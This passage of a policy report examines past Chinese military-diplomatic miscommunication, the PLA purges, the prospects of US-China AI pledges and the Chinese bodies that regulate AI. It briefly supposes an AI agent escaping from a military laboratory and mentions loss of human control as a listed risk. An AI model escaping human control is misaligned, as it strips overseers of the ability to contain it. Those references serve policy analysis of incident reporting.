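But a ministry can also stay silent because it knows but lacks permission to speak. Richard Lawless, a senior Pentagon official, called it "farfetched" that Hu had not known, since Hu chaired the Central Military Commission. A commentary in SpaceNews noted that China's December 2006 defence white paper had dropped its usual call for space arms control. The MFA helps write those papers, so the army can't have been acting alone. This is good evidence that the leadership had changed its policy, though it doesn't show that the diplomats knew a date.

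Mulvenon suggested watching whether anyone lost his job over the test, and named Chen Bingde, whose department had almost certainly run it. Chen became chief of the general staff that September, so Hu apparently did not think Chen had defied him.

*A Different View of China's ASAT Test* (Lewis, Kulacki and Hitchens, 2007) reports that Chinese insiders familiar with the programme saw the anti-satellite test as a case of the bureaucracy failing to foresee the foreign reaction. Chinese estimates of the debris had been fairly accurate, but engineers had probably told officials that the added risk of damage to another satellite was about 1%, which would have given them little reason to expect a diplomatic crisis. The United States had also tracked three earlier tests of the weapon without protesting, so Beijing had some reason to expect no protest this time.

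### The fighter, January 2011

The PLA flew its J-20 stealth fighter for the first time on 11 January 2011, a few hours before Hu met Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, in Beijing. When Gates raised the flight, Hu seemed not to know about it, according to American officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Military tests China stealth fighter without telling leaders* (2011). Hu told Gates that the military had planned the flight earlier and that the timing was a coincidence.

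This is the weakest of the three cases because it depends on how Americans interpreted the facial expressions of the Chinese officials they met. Analysts at RANE (2011) found the officials' apparent surprise hard to believe, since the prototype had been in view on an airfield in Chengdu for more than two weeks. In Radio Free Asia's *China's Fighter Jet Triggers Power Play*, one expert said that civilian leaders had probably given tacit approval to a more assertive military diplomacy.

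Gates spoke of a "disconnect" between civilian and military leaders, but said he had no doubt that Hu and the civilian leadership controlled the armed forces (Los Angeles Times' *Gates confident of China leader's control over military* (2011)). These remarks are compatible. If Swaine is right that leaders heard little about individual tests, Hu could have had full control of the air force without knowing about that Tuesday's test.

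### The balloon, February 2023

The balloon is the only one of the three cases from Xi's time, and the best documented. American agencies tracked it from its launch on Hainan island in late January, Nicas reported, and officials came to think that it was meant for Guam and Hawaii but that the wind blew it off course. At about 6:30 pm on 1 February, the State Department formally protested to a senior Chinese diplomat in Washington, who seemed surprised. More than 24 hours passed before MFA officials told the American embassy in Beijing that the balloon was a harmless civilian craft. Another message, saying that its operators were trying to hurry it out of American airspace, arrived only hours before a fighter shot it down on 4 February.

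Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's head of policy, said that Xi probably knew about the balloon programme but not about this balloon (Schmitt and Montague (2023), in *Balloon Crisis Highlighted a Split in China's Leadership, Pentagon Official Says*). American intelligence agencies concluded that the PLA had not told Xi about the balloon until it was over the United States, according to The Japan Times (2023). Beijing has never accepted these accounts. Its spokeswoman called President Biden's remarks about Xi absurd and repeated that the balloon was for weather research (Fortune, 2023).

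Alfred Wu, a political scientist in Singapore, took the opposite view. He told CNN (2023) that Xi wants total control and would not tolerate officers running such a mission without him, and that Washington may have said otherwise to let him save face. That motive could explain the briefings in February, when both governments hoped to resume talks. It fits less well with Biden telling donors in June that not knowing had been a great embarrassment for Xi (The Irish Times (2023)).

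Mark Parker Young, a former American intelligence officer, also thinks Xi's grip on the PLA rules out deliberate defiance. In an analysis for the Atlantic Council, he explains how the incident could have happened without it. PLA officers had little part in preparing the American secretary of state's visit to Beijing, which the balloon wrecked, and may hardly have been thinking about it. They also had reason to think nobody would notice the balloon, because the Americans had missed at least three earlier flights. Old membership lists suggest that China's top diplomat and the chief of the PLA's joint staff both sat on the National Security Commission. So Xi had built the kind of coordinating body that Swaine found missing in 2011, but it still failed to connect the balloon flight with the visit.

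Centralisation may have made this worse. Drew Thompson, another Singapore-based analyst, told CNN that officers junior enough to monitor individual missions may lack the authority or training to judge the missions' political risk.

In all three cases, the most likely explanation is that the leader had approved a programme and nobody warned the diplomats about a particular event. This explanation requires secrecy and separate chains of command, but not a rogue army. It also means an MFA denial is poor evidence of what China's leaders intended. However, three incidents in sixteen years is a small sample, and people remember them because they went wrong.

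After the shootdown, the American defence secretary tried to telephone his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who refused the call. The refusal had little to do with fragmentation, since the two men had a way to talk and the Chinese side chose not to use it. A new AI incident channel could fail in the same way even if every Chinese office passed on its reports promptly.

### Who watches AI for the generals

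The Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission is the main body known to follow AI research for the military. Since 2018 it has had local "rapid response groups", which have been visibly active in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. Asia Society describes them as sensors that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. If a Shenzhen company made an important advance in AI, the generals could therefore hear of it without going through the CAC or any other civilian regulator.

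These groups bring information into the military, and no public evidence suggests they share any with foreigners. A separate office under the Central Military Commission handles the PLA's foreign contacts. If an AI agent escaped from a military laboratory, the report would presumably go up the military chain and would reach the civilian incident channel only if someone near the top of that chain agreed.

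Foreigners have also had trouble keeping track of whom to talk to. USIP (2023) linked the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023 to the Strategic Support Force, which ran the PLA's space, cyber and electronic warfare. Xi abolished that force in 2024 and divided its work among new forces.

### The purges

Xi began removing senior officers in large numbers in the summer of 2023, starting with the force that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. Beijing's published charges mostly concern corruption and disloyalty, so there is no good reason to treat the purge as a punishment for the balloon incident, though Xi had been furious with his generals over it. Wei Fenghe, who had refused the telephone call, was among those expelled from the Party. In early 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission,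 and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The Jamestown Foundation thought close readers of the army's own newspaper could have predicted it. That left only the head of discipline from the six generals who had joined the commission with Xi in 2022.

The purge has also reached scientists. In March 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences removed Liu Guozhi, who ran the Science and Technology Commission from 2016 to 2021, from its list of members. According to Asia Society, the local groups seem to have continued their routine work of following AI despite the loss of leaders.

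The damage to continuity is clearer among the most senior officers. Young had called the Joint Staff Department the natural place to reconcile military operations with foreign policy. Its chief at the time, Liu Zhenli, had spent nearly all of the previous forty years in army posts in China. His lack of foreign experience was typical. A 2021 study found that no serving four-star Chinese officer had been posted abroad, compared with 58% of American ones. The purged generals' replacements will probably know no more about foreign militaries, and will have had less time in the job.

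The effect on candour is harder to measure, because outsiders cannot hear what officers tell Xi. Kahl suspected that when Xi asked about the balloon, his officers began to "backpedal and to make excuses". That was before the purges. Officers who have since watched their superiors disappear have more reason to hide mistakes, but also more reason to obey clear orders. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, from the German research institute SWP, describes an extreme concentration of decisions in Xi's hands, which the purges have presumably increased. Under an AI agreement, officers would therefore probably be more likely to carry out Xi's orders but less likely to report to him accurately.

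### Which military promises could hold

A pledge to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, such as the one Xi and Biden made in 2024, should be among the easiest for China to keep. Very few people take part in that decision, they all answer to the Central Military Commission, and Xi has shown no wish to hand power to other people or to software. For the same reasons, the pledge probably changed little, which fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that states often comply with agreements because those agreements require little change.

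The understanding of November 2026 on human involvement in military decisions covers far more. Carrying it out still requires only one chain of command, but that chain extends to drone units and missile crews and depends on the engineers who write targeting software. If an officer has two seconds to approve a target that the software picked, the approval may not count as human involvement. Xi would have to rely on commanders to tell him whether officers were exercising real judgment.

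A promise to warn the other side about military AI tests or accidents looks least likely to hold, because it would depend on the links between the military and the diplomats that failed in 2007 and 2023.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Most of the specialists Saunders and Lutes consulted thought that even a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be extremely hard to verify, even though a destroyed satellite leaves hundreds of pieces of debris that other countries can track. A photograph of a drone does not show whether a person chose its target. Neither China nor the United States can look inside the other's command systems, so each may suspect the other of automating in secret and decide to do the same.

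Some of those specialists still saw value in looser arrangements, such as a code of conduct for space. After the 2007 test, the MFA could truthfully say that China had broken no treaty, but a relevant pledge would have made the test harder to defend. Stephen Hadley, the American national security adviser at the time, hoped that foreign protests would force the issue up to Hu. A pledge by the leader gets his attention before anything has gone wrong. If the pledge is in Xi's own name, a careless officer also risks more, because ignoring it means disobeying Xi.

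Declarations can also give specialists something to work on. At an unofficial meeting in Dubai in November 2025, more than thirty Chinese and American participants, including Kahl, used the 2024 statement as their starting point for discussing AI and nuclear weapons (Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025)). Such meetings do not bind either government, but officials might not have allowed the subject to be discussed without the leaders' statement.

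China's past statements on space support both sides of this argument. Its defence white papers opposed weapons in space from 1998 to 2004 while the PLA was developing one, which suggests that declarations are worth little. But the 2006 paper left the passage out, which a careful reader could have taken as a warning, and the test followed within weeks. Foreign governments should probably worry if Beijing ever stops repeating its position on human control.

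An agreement's wording could also fail to cover the dangerous activity. The treaty that China had long promoted dealt with weapons placed in space, so it would not have banned the ground-launched missile China fired in 2007. Two months after the test, Premier Wen Jiabao said that China's position on the peaceful use of space had not changed. A pledge about military "decisions" could leave a similar gap, for instance by covering the order to fire but not the software that drew up the target list.

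Beijing could make its pledge somewhat more believable by publishing the order that puts it into effect. The Pentagon published a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. A Chinese equivalent would show that Xi had ordered the military to carry out the pledge, and it would name the office responsible. Foreigners would still have no way to tell whether the drone units were following the order.

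## Which Chinese bodies decide on AI

Xi can give the armed forces an order about AI through a single commission, but on the civilian side the same order would have to go to about nine bodies. Beijing has never publicly confirmed which of them is supposed to coordinate the others. Foreign researchers think it is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission.

### How outsiders know who has power

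Chinese AI documents have become clearer about who is responsible for what. Calero, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared five texts published between 2016 and 2024. The two oldest, an industry plan and the 2017 national AI plan, set large goals but seldom named anyone to meet them. The 2023 regulation on generative AI gave duties to named departments and to companies. But a draft AI law that a group of Chinese scholars published in 2024 still assigned many tasks simply to "the State".

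A body's place in a regulation's list of signatories is one measure of its influence, and these rankings affect budgets and careers, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). The CAC signed the 2023 regulation first, followed by the NDRC and then five other bodies. The NDRC's signature suggests that it was gaining power, because it had not signed the earlier regulations on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Singer and Sheehan draw the same conclusion from its second place, but this is weaker evidence, because the signatories after the CAC appear in the State Council's usual order of ministries, which puts the NDRC near the top anyway.

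The same paper divides the years since 2017 into periods with different lead agencies. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led until early 2020. The CAC then led until late 2022, when it began sharing the lead with the NDRC. For the period that began with DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Singer and Sheehan listed the lead agency as "TBD".

Sheehan relies partly on what people in China have told him, because documents can't show who wins an argument in private. He warns in his 2026 guide that turf wars are very hard to follow from outside, and that readers should treat parts of the guide as informed speculation. Asia Society's June 2026 briefing cites mainly official statements, press reports and other think tanks. Some of its most interesting details, such as a semiconductor group with an office inside the NDRC, rest on unconfirmed reports. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers*,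 Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied China's AI safety institute using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents, but could not establish how the institute relates to the government.

These sources also overlap. Singer co-wrote both 2025 papers, which the Carnegie Endowment published. Sheehan co-wrote one and commented on a draft of the other, and Asia Society cites Carnegie's work on the safety institute. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate investigations. They also differ on at least one fact. Asia Society reports that a vice-minister of science represented China at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while Sheehan names a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, though both may have attended.

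### The regulator and the coordinator

The CAC has the clearest legal powers, since it leads the writing of binding AI rules and runs the filing process. It gets technical help from TC260, a standards committee, and CNCERT/CC, an emergency-response centre. In September 2025 the two issued version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which grades risks and covers cyberattacks, nuclear, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of human control. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety, which is helping to turn the list into technical standards.

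The CAC reaches the top leadership through Cai Qi. He also holds a position in the Central National Security Commission, and Xinhua reported that he became president of the National Academy of Governance in June 2026. Asia Society expects warnings about AI from the CAC to reach the leadership quickly. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why the agency has paid so much attention to political content. According to Sheehan, the CAC has little experience discussing technical or regulatory matters with foreign officials.

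The NDRC is an economic planner with great influence over public investment. Before 2023, its work on AI was mostly building computing infrastructure. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT showed how far Chinese companies had fallen behind, the leadership gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries. He has heard that one of its vice-chairs runs a working group to do this but could not confirm it, and he does not know how well the coordination works. Singer and Sheehan describe a more visible tool, a review of whether new regulations would harm the economy. The NDRC could use such a review to weaken or delay a rule on model testing.

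The NDRC would have a reason to do so because it also leads AI Plus, the State Council's plan to spread AI through the economy. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reported in November that NDRC officials had presented the next stage of that plan, for 2026 to 2030. If the NDRC is the coordinator, it is responsible for settling disputes between growth and safety while also being responsible for growth.

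Several leaders have ties to the NDRC. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier and a member of the Standing Committee, is officially responsible for it. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who negotiates with the United States on trade, used to run it, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now. Premier Li Qiang outranks both vice-premiers. Sheehan thinks these ties make the NDRC a useful counterpart but admits he does not know their combined effect. They might give the NDRC several ways to get a decision, or they might require several people to agree before it can get one.

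Beijing has also moved some of the CAC's authority to the NDRC. In 2023 it created the National Data Administration under the NDRC to get companies to make more use of data. The new body's first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a compromise. Its early attempts to inventory companies' data reportedly met resistance, so even the NDRC's backing does not guarantee that companies will disclose what data they hold.

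### The other civilian bodies

MIIT arguably has the most technical knowledge of the ministries. It sets industrial standards, co-signs the CAC's rules and supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests and certifies AI products. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees the ministry. He also oversees state-owned assets, which gives him influence over data centres and over whether state bodies may buy foreign AI chips.

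MOST has become less important as a regulator. It probably wrote the 2017 plan, and it began the push for ethics reviews of AI research, but MIIT took the lead when the reviews became a regulation in 2025. In 2023 MOST became the office of a revived Party commission on science and technology, which Ding Xuexiang chairs. People at MOST told Sheehan they see the ministry as China's equivalent of the White House science office. It can fund research and warn leaders about where AI is heading, but it has little direct role in regulating companies.

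The Department of Arms Control coordinates AI policy within China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA), and Sheehan reports that the department's head holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. Sun Xiaobo held that title in August 2026, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). The MFA can draft a text and win support for it at the United Nations. It relies on outside experts for technical advice, especially Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, led by the policy scholar Xue Lan.

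The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) has a strong link to China's top leadership through Wang Yi, the country's senior diplomat. Wang sits on the Politburo and directs the office of the Party's foreign affairs commission (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue*, 2026). He can take a problem to Xi, but that does not let the MFA's AI coordinator tell the Cyberspace Administration of China what to test.

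The Ministry of Commerce controls exports and takes part in trade talks, so it could help arrange a deal linking AI safety to chips or minerals, but Asia Society cautions that higher-ranking bodies such as the NDRC can take over sensitive cases. The Ministry of Finance has almost no role in AI policy, but one of its vice-ministers, Liao Min, reportedly helped Bessent set up the AI dialogue before the May 2026 summit. Sheehan thinks the ministry might keep a coordinating role because it is the US Treasury's natural counterpart.

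The Ministry of Public Security runs the police. Its cybersecurity bureau enforces the graded protection system, which requires companies to secure their networks according to how much harm a breach would do. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-espionage. Both ministries could learn of an AI incident before the CAC does. Outsiders know much less about their role in AI policy than about the economic ministries' role. Lieberthal found the same imbalance in research on China in the 1980s.

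| Body | Main powers over AI | Technical capacity | Leaders above it | What it could deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Binding rules; filing | TC260, CNCERT/CC | Cai Qi | Tests for public services; companies' incident reports |
| NDRC | Investment, AI Plus, economic review of rules | Little for testing models | Ding Xuexiang, He Lifeng, Li Qiang | A common position among ministries; influence over data centres |
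| MIIT | Industrial standards; co-signs CAC rules | CAICT and other institutes | Zhang Guoqing | Laboratories and standards |
| MOST | Research funds and strategy | Expert committees | Ding Xuexiang | Scientific advice to leaders |
| MFA | Diplomacy; no power over companies | Outside experts | Wang Yi | A negotiated text |
| Commerce | Export controls and trade talks | No known model testing | He Lifeng | Trade concessions tied to AI |
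| Finance | Very few | No known model testing | Ding Xuexiang | A line to the US Treasury |
| Public Security | Network security and policing | Cyber specialists | Cai Qi has influence | Investigations of AI-enabled crime |
| State Security | Intelligence and counter-espionage | Testing for cyber vulnerabilities | Cai Qi has influence | Threat information, if it agrees to share any |

### New appointments in 2026

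Between June and October 2026, the State Council changed several of the deputies who would handle the daily work of an agreement. In June it removed a deputy head of the NDRC and a vice-minister of MOST, according to Xinhua's *State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026), and three weeks later Xinhua reported new appointments at both bodies. On 20 September it made Yu Xiaohui a vice-minister at MIIT and replaced Niu Yibing with Zhang Yongjun as a deputy director of the CAC, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026). On 30 October it removed Chen Ronghui as deputy head of the National Data Administration, Xinhua reported.

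The announcements include no reasons and no mention of a new AI agency. Officials did inaugurate a new company in October, the China National Data Group in Xiong'an, near Beijing. It is meant to speed up the use of data and support AI development, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026), so it adds to the part of the system that promotes AI.

Yu's appointment as a vice-minister of MIIT may matter most for safety, because Yu was previously president of CAICT (CNR, *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长*, 2026), one of China's main testing institutes. Three days after the appointment, Yu spoke for MIIT about how AI would change communications networks (周, *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级*, 2026).

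### Testers without power

Such moves could help narrow what Asia Society calls the expertise-authority gap, in which the bodies that can test AI models are not the ones with power.

China has several capable testers besides CAICT. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large research institute, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also tests models, but the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025, which would make cooperation awkward. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Singer and colleagues found that Chinese institutes test for a wide range of risks, including harm to China's image and advice on making dangerous chemicals, but that outsiders often can't judge the quality of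 the work.

If the Shanghai laboratory discovered that an unreleased model from a Hangzhou company gave useful help with a dangerous pathogen, it could tell the company, publish a paper or call a contact in Beijing, but it couldn't stop the model's release. The CAC could refuse to approve a public service built on the model, provided its own testers understood the finding. The police or state security could presumably act at once, but someone would have to persuade them that a laboratory score was a security matter.

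The United States has the same gap, so fragmentation in China can't be its only cause. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows more than any other part of the government about testing frontier models, but it works by voluntary agreement and cannot block a release. Asia Society still thinks China is behind in some respects. American testers work closely with AI companies, and since April 2024 the US nuclear agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting. Chinese institutes do not appear to have equally close ties to companies, or a way to run classified tests with the police or biosecurity experts.

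The gap may be narrower than that comparison suggests, because the CAC, which can refuse a launch, oversees the technical staff at TC260 and CNCERT/CC. But those staff seem to lack a record of stopping a frontier model because it was dangerous.

Asia Society thinks the system is fragmented by design. It says Xi has balanced the senior leaders' portfolios since the 2022 Party congress and avoided putting all of AI under one chain of command. If so, he could close much of the gap by merging a few offices, and his not having done so reflects his priorities more than the limits of his power. But outsiders are inferring a design from its results, and Xi may just not have got round to merging the offices. Asia Society also accepts that mistrust and competition between the two countries remain fundamental, and claims only that weak institutions can lead them to miss chances to cooperate when both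 leaders want to.

### How China got a safety institute

In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes, at a summit in Bletchley Park that China also attended. Some Chinese scientists and policy scholars who worried about catastrophic risks wanted a Chinese equivalent. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several of them responded warmly when the US-based physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea. A month later the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Singer and colleagues report that some people took this as a sign that top leaders cared about frontier risks, though the text did not specify which risks.

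China's stronger reason to set up an institute was international membership. The United States was preparing to host the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and China did not want to be left out. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told Chinese experts that China would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation.

That led different parts of the bureaucracy to compete for control of the new institute through the late summer and autumn, Sheehan heard. Would-be institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent China's official one. Zeng Yi had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations with a similar name on it. Rumours spread that an announcement was close, but the November meeting ended without one.

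The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association brought together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its least expected member was the China Center for Information Industry Development, an MIIT body with little history in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or represent industry.

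Setting up the new body as an association spared the government from choosing among rival candidates, but it left the body with few resources of its own. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research team or budget, while Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The association's telephone number and address were Tsinghua's, and its website was only in English. The name also suggests a compromise, since "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

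It is still uncertain who won the contest. CnAISDA is not formally part of the government, and Fu said only that it had government support. Sheehan and others were told that it comes under the NDRC. Singer and colleagues considered this possible but couldn't confirm it.

These events fit the theory of fragmented authoritarianism well. Bodies of similar rank competed for the same role, the decision took so long that China missed the meeting, and many of them ended up sharing the role without any one in control. But Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks of existing organisations, despite having very different political systems. Chinese leaders may also have wanted only a respectable delegation to send abroad, and an association without laboratories would have been enough for that.

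Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA a significant victory for the people who had long warned about catastrophic risks. It gave them an official platform, which they may have used to influence the leadership. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, where Xi spoke of unprecedented risks and the leadership called for systems to monitor AI and respond to emergencies. The timing suggests such influence, but these experts had access to leaders before the association existed. Xue Lan already advised the State Council, for example, and Xi had written a public letter praising Andrew Yao, the computer scientist and the group's most famous member.

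Asia Society is more concerned about CnAISDA's limits. The association does not test models itself, although several members do, and an American agency looking for its Chinese equivalent would find a network rather than a single agency. Asia Society hopes the dialogue with Washington will push Beijing to give real authority to a few of the members. Sheehan also doubts that the association has any power its members didn't already have.

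These assessments are compatible. Safety advocates won access and legitimacy, a real achievement in a government preoccupied with growth, but not the right to examine a company's model or delay its release. A foreign government could use CnAISDA to find the right experts, but it would be unwise to treat CnAISDA's promises as commitments by the Chinese government.

### Who should speak for China

Sheehan favours the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) to head China's delegation. Bessent appeared to be leading for the United States, which made He Lifeng the obvious counterpart, and the NDRC has close ties to him and a coordinating role. Under Sheehan's plan, the Cyberspace Administration of China might lead a working group on testing, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' Department of Arms Control would probably head the delegation if the NDRC did not. Sheehan would also like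 more Party commissions to attend.

Asia Society is less impressed by the NDRC, whose AI work mostly concerns data centres and industry. It also doubts that an arms-control approach would suit talks about testing and releasing commercial models. It thinks the most important person is whoever can explain frontier AI to Xi and shape his judgement of it. That suggests Cai Qi, who may seldom meet an American negotiator. Asia Society would also find it encouraging if Zeng Yi joined the delegation.

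Sheehan and Asia Society disagree partly about what the leader of a delegation should do. Sheehan wants someone who can get the ministries to agree, while Asia Society worries that the ministries might agree on something that nobody in the room can evaluate or that the security services have never accepted.

By September 2026 the US and Chinese governments had assigned AI talks to trade officials. He Lifeng met Bessent in New York on 20 September with AI on the agenda, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that four days later a Ministry of Commerce spokesman announced that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the economic and trade talks. This arrangement makes it easier to trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs. Its weakness is that He Lifeng's portfolio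 of finance and commerce excludes the CAC and the two security ministries.

The NDRC has also taken on some of the diplomacy. Asia Society had described the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is setting up in Shanghai, as one of the channels for the MFA's work on AI. But in November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, told the press that the organisation had 38 founding members and was preparing to operate, according to CRI's *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026).

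### Which bodies each agreement would need

The present arrangement is probably good enough for talks. He Lifeng can speak with authority on the economy, and the NDRC or the MFA can assemble a delegation and work out a common position.

An incident channel needs different people. CNCERT/CC could sensibly run it because emergency response is already its job, but it would need permission to tell foreigners anything sensitive, and the police or state security might hold the most important facts. Cai Qi sits above the CAC and has a role in national security, so he is better placed than He Lifeng to settle a dispute between the CAC and the police or state security. Support from trade officials alone would not show Americans whether the channel will work. As of 17 November, public statements had not specified who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,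 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs could draft a declaration of restraint, and Wang Yi could take it to Xi. If the declaration covered civilian AI as well as weapons, the Cyberspace Administration of China would have to turn it into rules for companies.

Shared testing practice seems to suit China's existing bodies best. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and TC260's working group could explain their methods, and the 2025 framework gives them a Chinese document to start from. The Straits Times reported that the dialogue planned for Shenzhen in November would deal with "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Chinese testers could probably get permission more easily to discuss chemical and biological misuse than cyber vulnerabilities, in which state security has a direct interest.

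The CAC would lead the drafting of any rule that required testing, and TC260 would write the standard. MIIT would provide laboratories and probably co-sign the rule. The NDRC's consent might be the hardest to get, especially if the rule raised industry's costs by covering models that companies use only in-house.

A limit on compute would shift most of the work from the CAC to the NDRC and MIIT, which deal with computing infrastructure and the companies that run it. Both would have to enforce the limit on an industry they are under orders to expand.

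## How China's own AI rules have been made and enforced

Beijing has been writing binding rules for algorithms and AI since 2021, though it has never capped how much compute a company may use. How it wrote these rules and how companies responded are the most direct evidence of what it can make Chinese developers do. The most important rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover chatbots and other services that generate text, images, sound or video.

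### How the 2023 measures got softer

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no other agency signed them. The draft required companies to be able to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse (DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023), which no company can do when it trains a model on billions of web pages.

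Comments closed on 10 May, and the CAC approved a revised text internally on 23 May. It did not publish that text until July, when six other bodies signed it too: the NDRC, MIIT, MOST, the education ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Radio and Television Administration. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compared the two versions. The main changes were:

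| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developing and using generative AI products, as well as serving the public | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to improve it |
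| Banned output | Companies must prevent a repeat within three months | Companies must stop it, remove it and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | None, though regulators can suspend a service |

A few clauses became stricter. The July text also covers foreign services that people in China can access and lets the CAC have them blocked.

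Sun and Zeng think that several changes came from comments by companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and by research institutes tied to MIIT. Baidu had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March and wanted to release it to everyone. Singer and Sheehan report that Baidu lobbied quietly, while Chinese scholars held roundtables and published their own amendments.

This looks a lot like the bargaining that Lieberthal described. The CAC drafted a strict rule alone, then needed other agencies' consent, and the final rule exempted in-house models and included three articles friendly to business. But the top leadership had also begun to worry more about growth, which may be why the NDRC was involved at all. The public record isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

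The July text kept the ban on subversive content and the requirement that output reflect "core socialist values", and extended both to users. Agencies could apparently bargain over data quality but not over political control.

### From crackdown to leniency

Companies had good reason to prefer quiet lobbying. Between 2020 and 2022 Beijing halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. It fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after Didi listed in the United States. It also destroyed most of the private tutoring industry. Hangzhou's stake in Alibaba and Ant didn't protect either company.

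The crackdown is probably the best evidence that Beijing can overrule a powerful technology company, but it is weaker evidence about routine regulation. The algorithm rules of the same period required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan consider too vague to enforce. A more specific clause led platforms to add a switch that lets users turn recommendations off.

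Singer and Sheehan attribute the swing between harshness and leniency to Chinese leaders' changing confidence. In 2021 the economy grew by 8.4%, and many in the Party thought China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. ChatGPT then showed that Chinese companies were behind, and by June 2023 youth unemployment had reached 21.3%. On this account, Beijing would be most willing to impose a costly safety rule when Chinese AI looks strong and the economy can bear the expense. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 met the first condition but not the second.

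### The AI law

Chinese officials planned to follow the interim measures with a law covering AI as a whole. The State Council's May 2023 legislative plan listed a draft, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023), but Beijing then postponed the law. Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, the scholars' draft of 2024, would have made developers liable for some misuse of their models and let them train on most copyrighted material.

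The legislature took a smaller step in October 2025, when it amended the Cybersecurity Law to mention AI safety and ethics, a change Singh reported while it was still a draft. The new article commits the state to better risk monitoring and ethical rules, but it sets no test that developers must pass. Changhao noted in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* that legislative committees had nothing meaningful to report on the AI law itself at the end of that year.

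Officials became more encouraging about a national AI law in 2026. In March the legislature's chairman, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In the same report he said the legislature planned to formulate a financial law that year, a much firmer commitment. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported in May that the cabinet wanted to speed up a comprehensive AI law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC also promised faster work, along with safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle. Caixin reported the next day that China still had no national AI law.

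Divided authority could explain the delay, since a comprehensive law would have to settle which agency is in charge, while separate rules let each agency keep its own field. But in 2021 the legislature passed major laws on data security and personal information, each within about a year of publishing the first draft, even though they also cut across many agencies' work. The leadership seems to have wanted those laws more. It may also prefer rules that agencies can rewrite quickly while the technology is changing.

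### Getting a chatbot through filing

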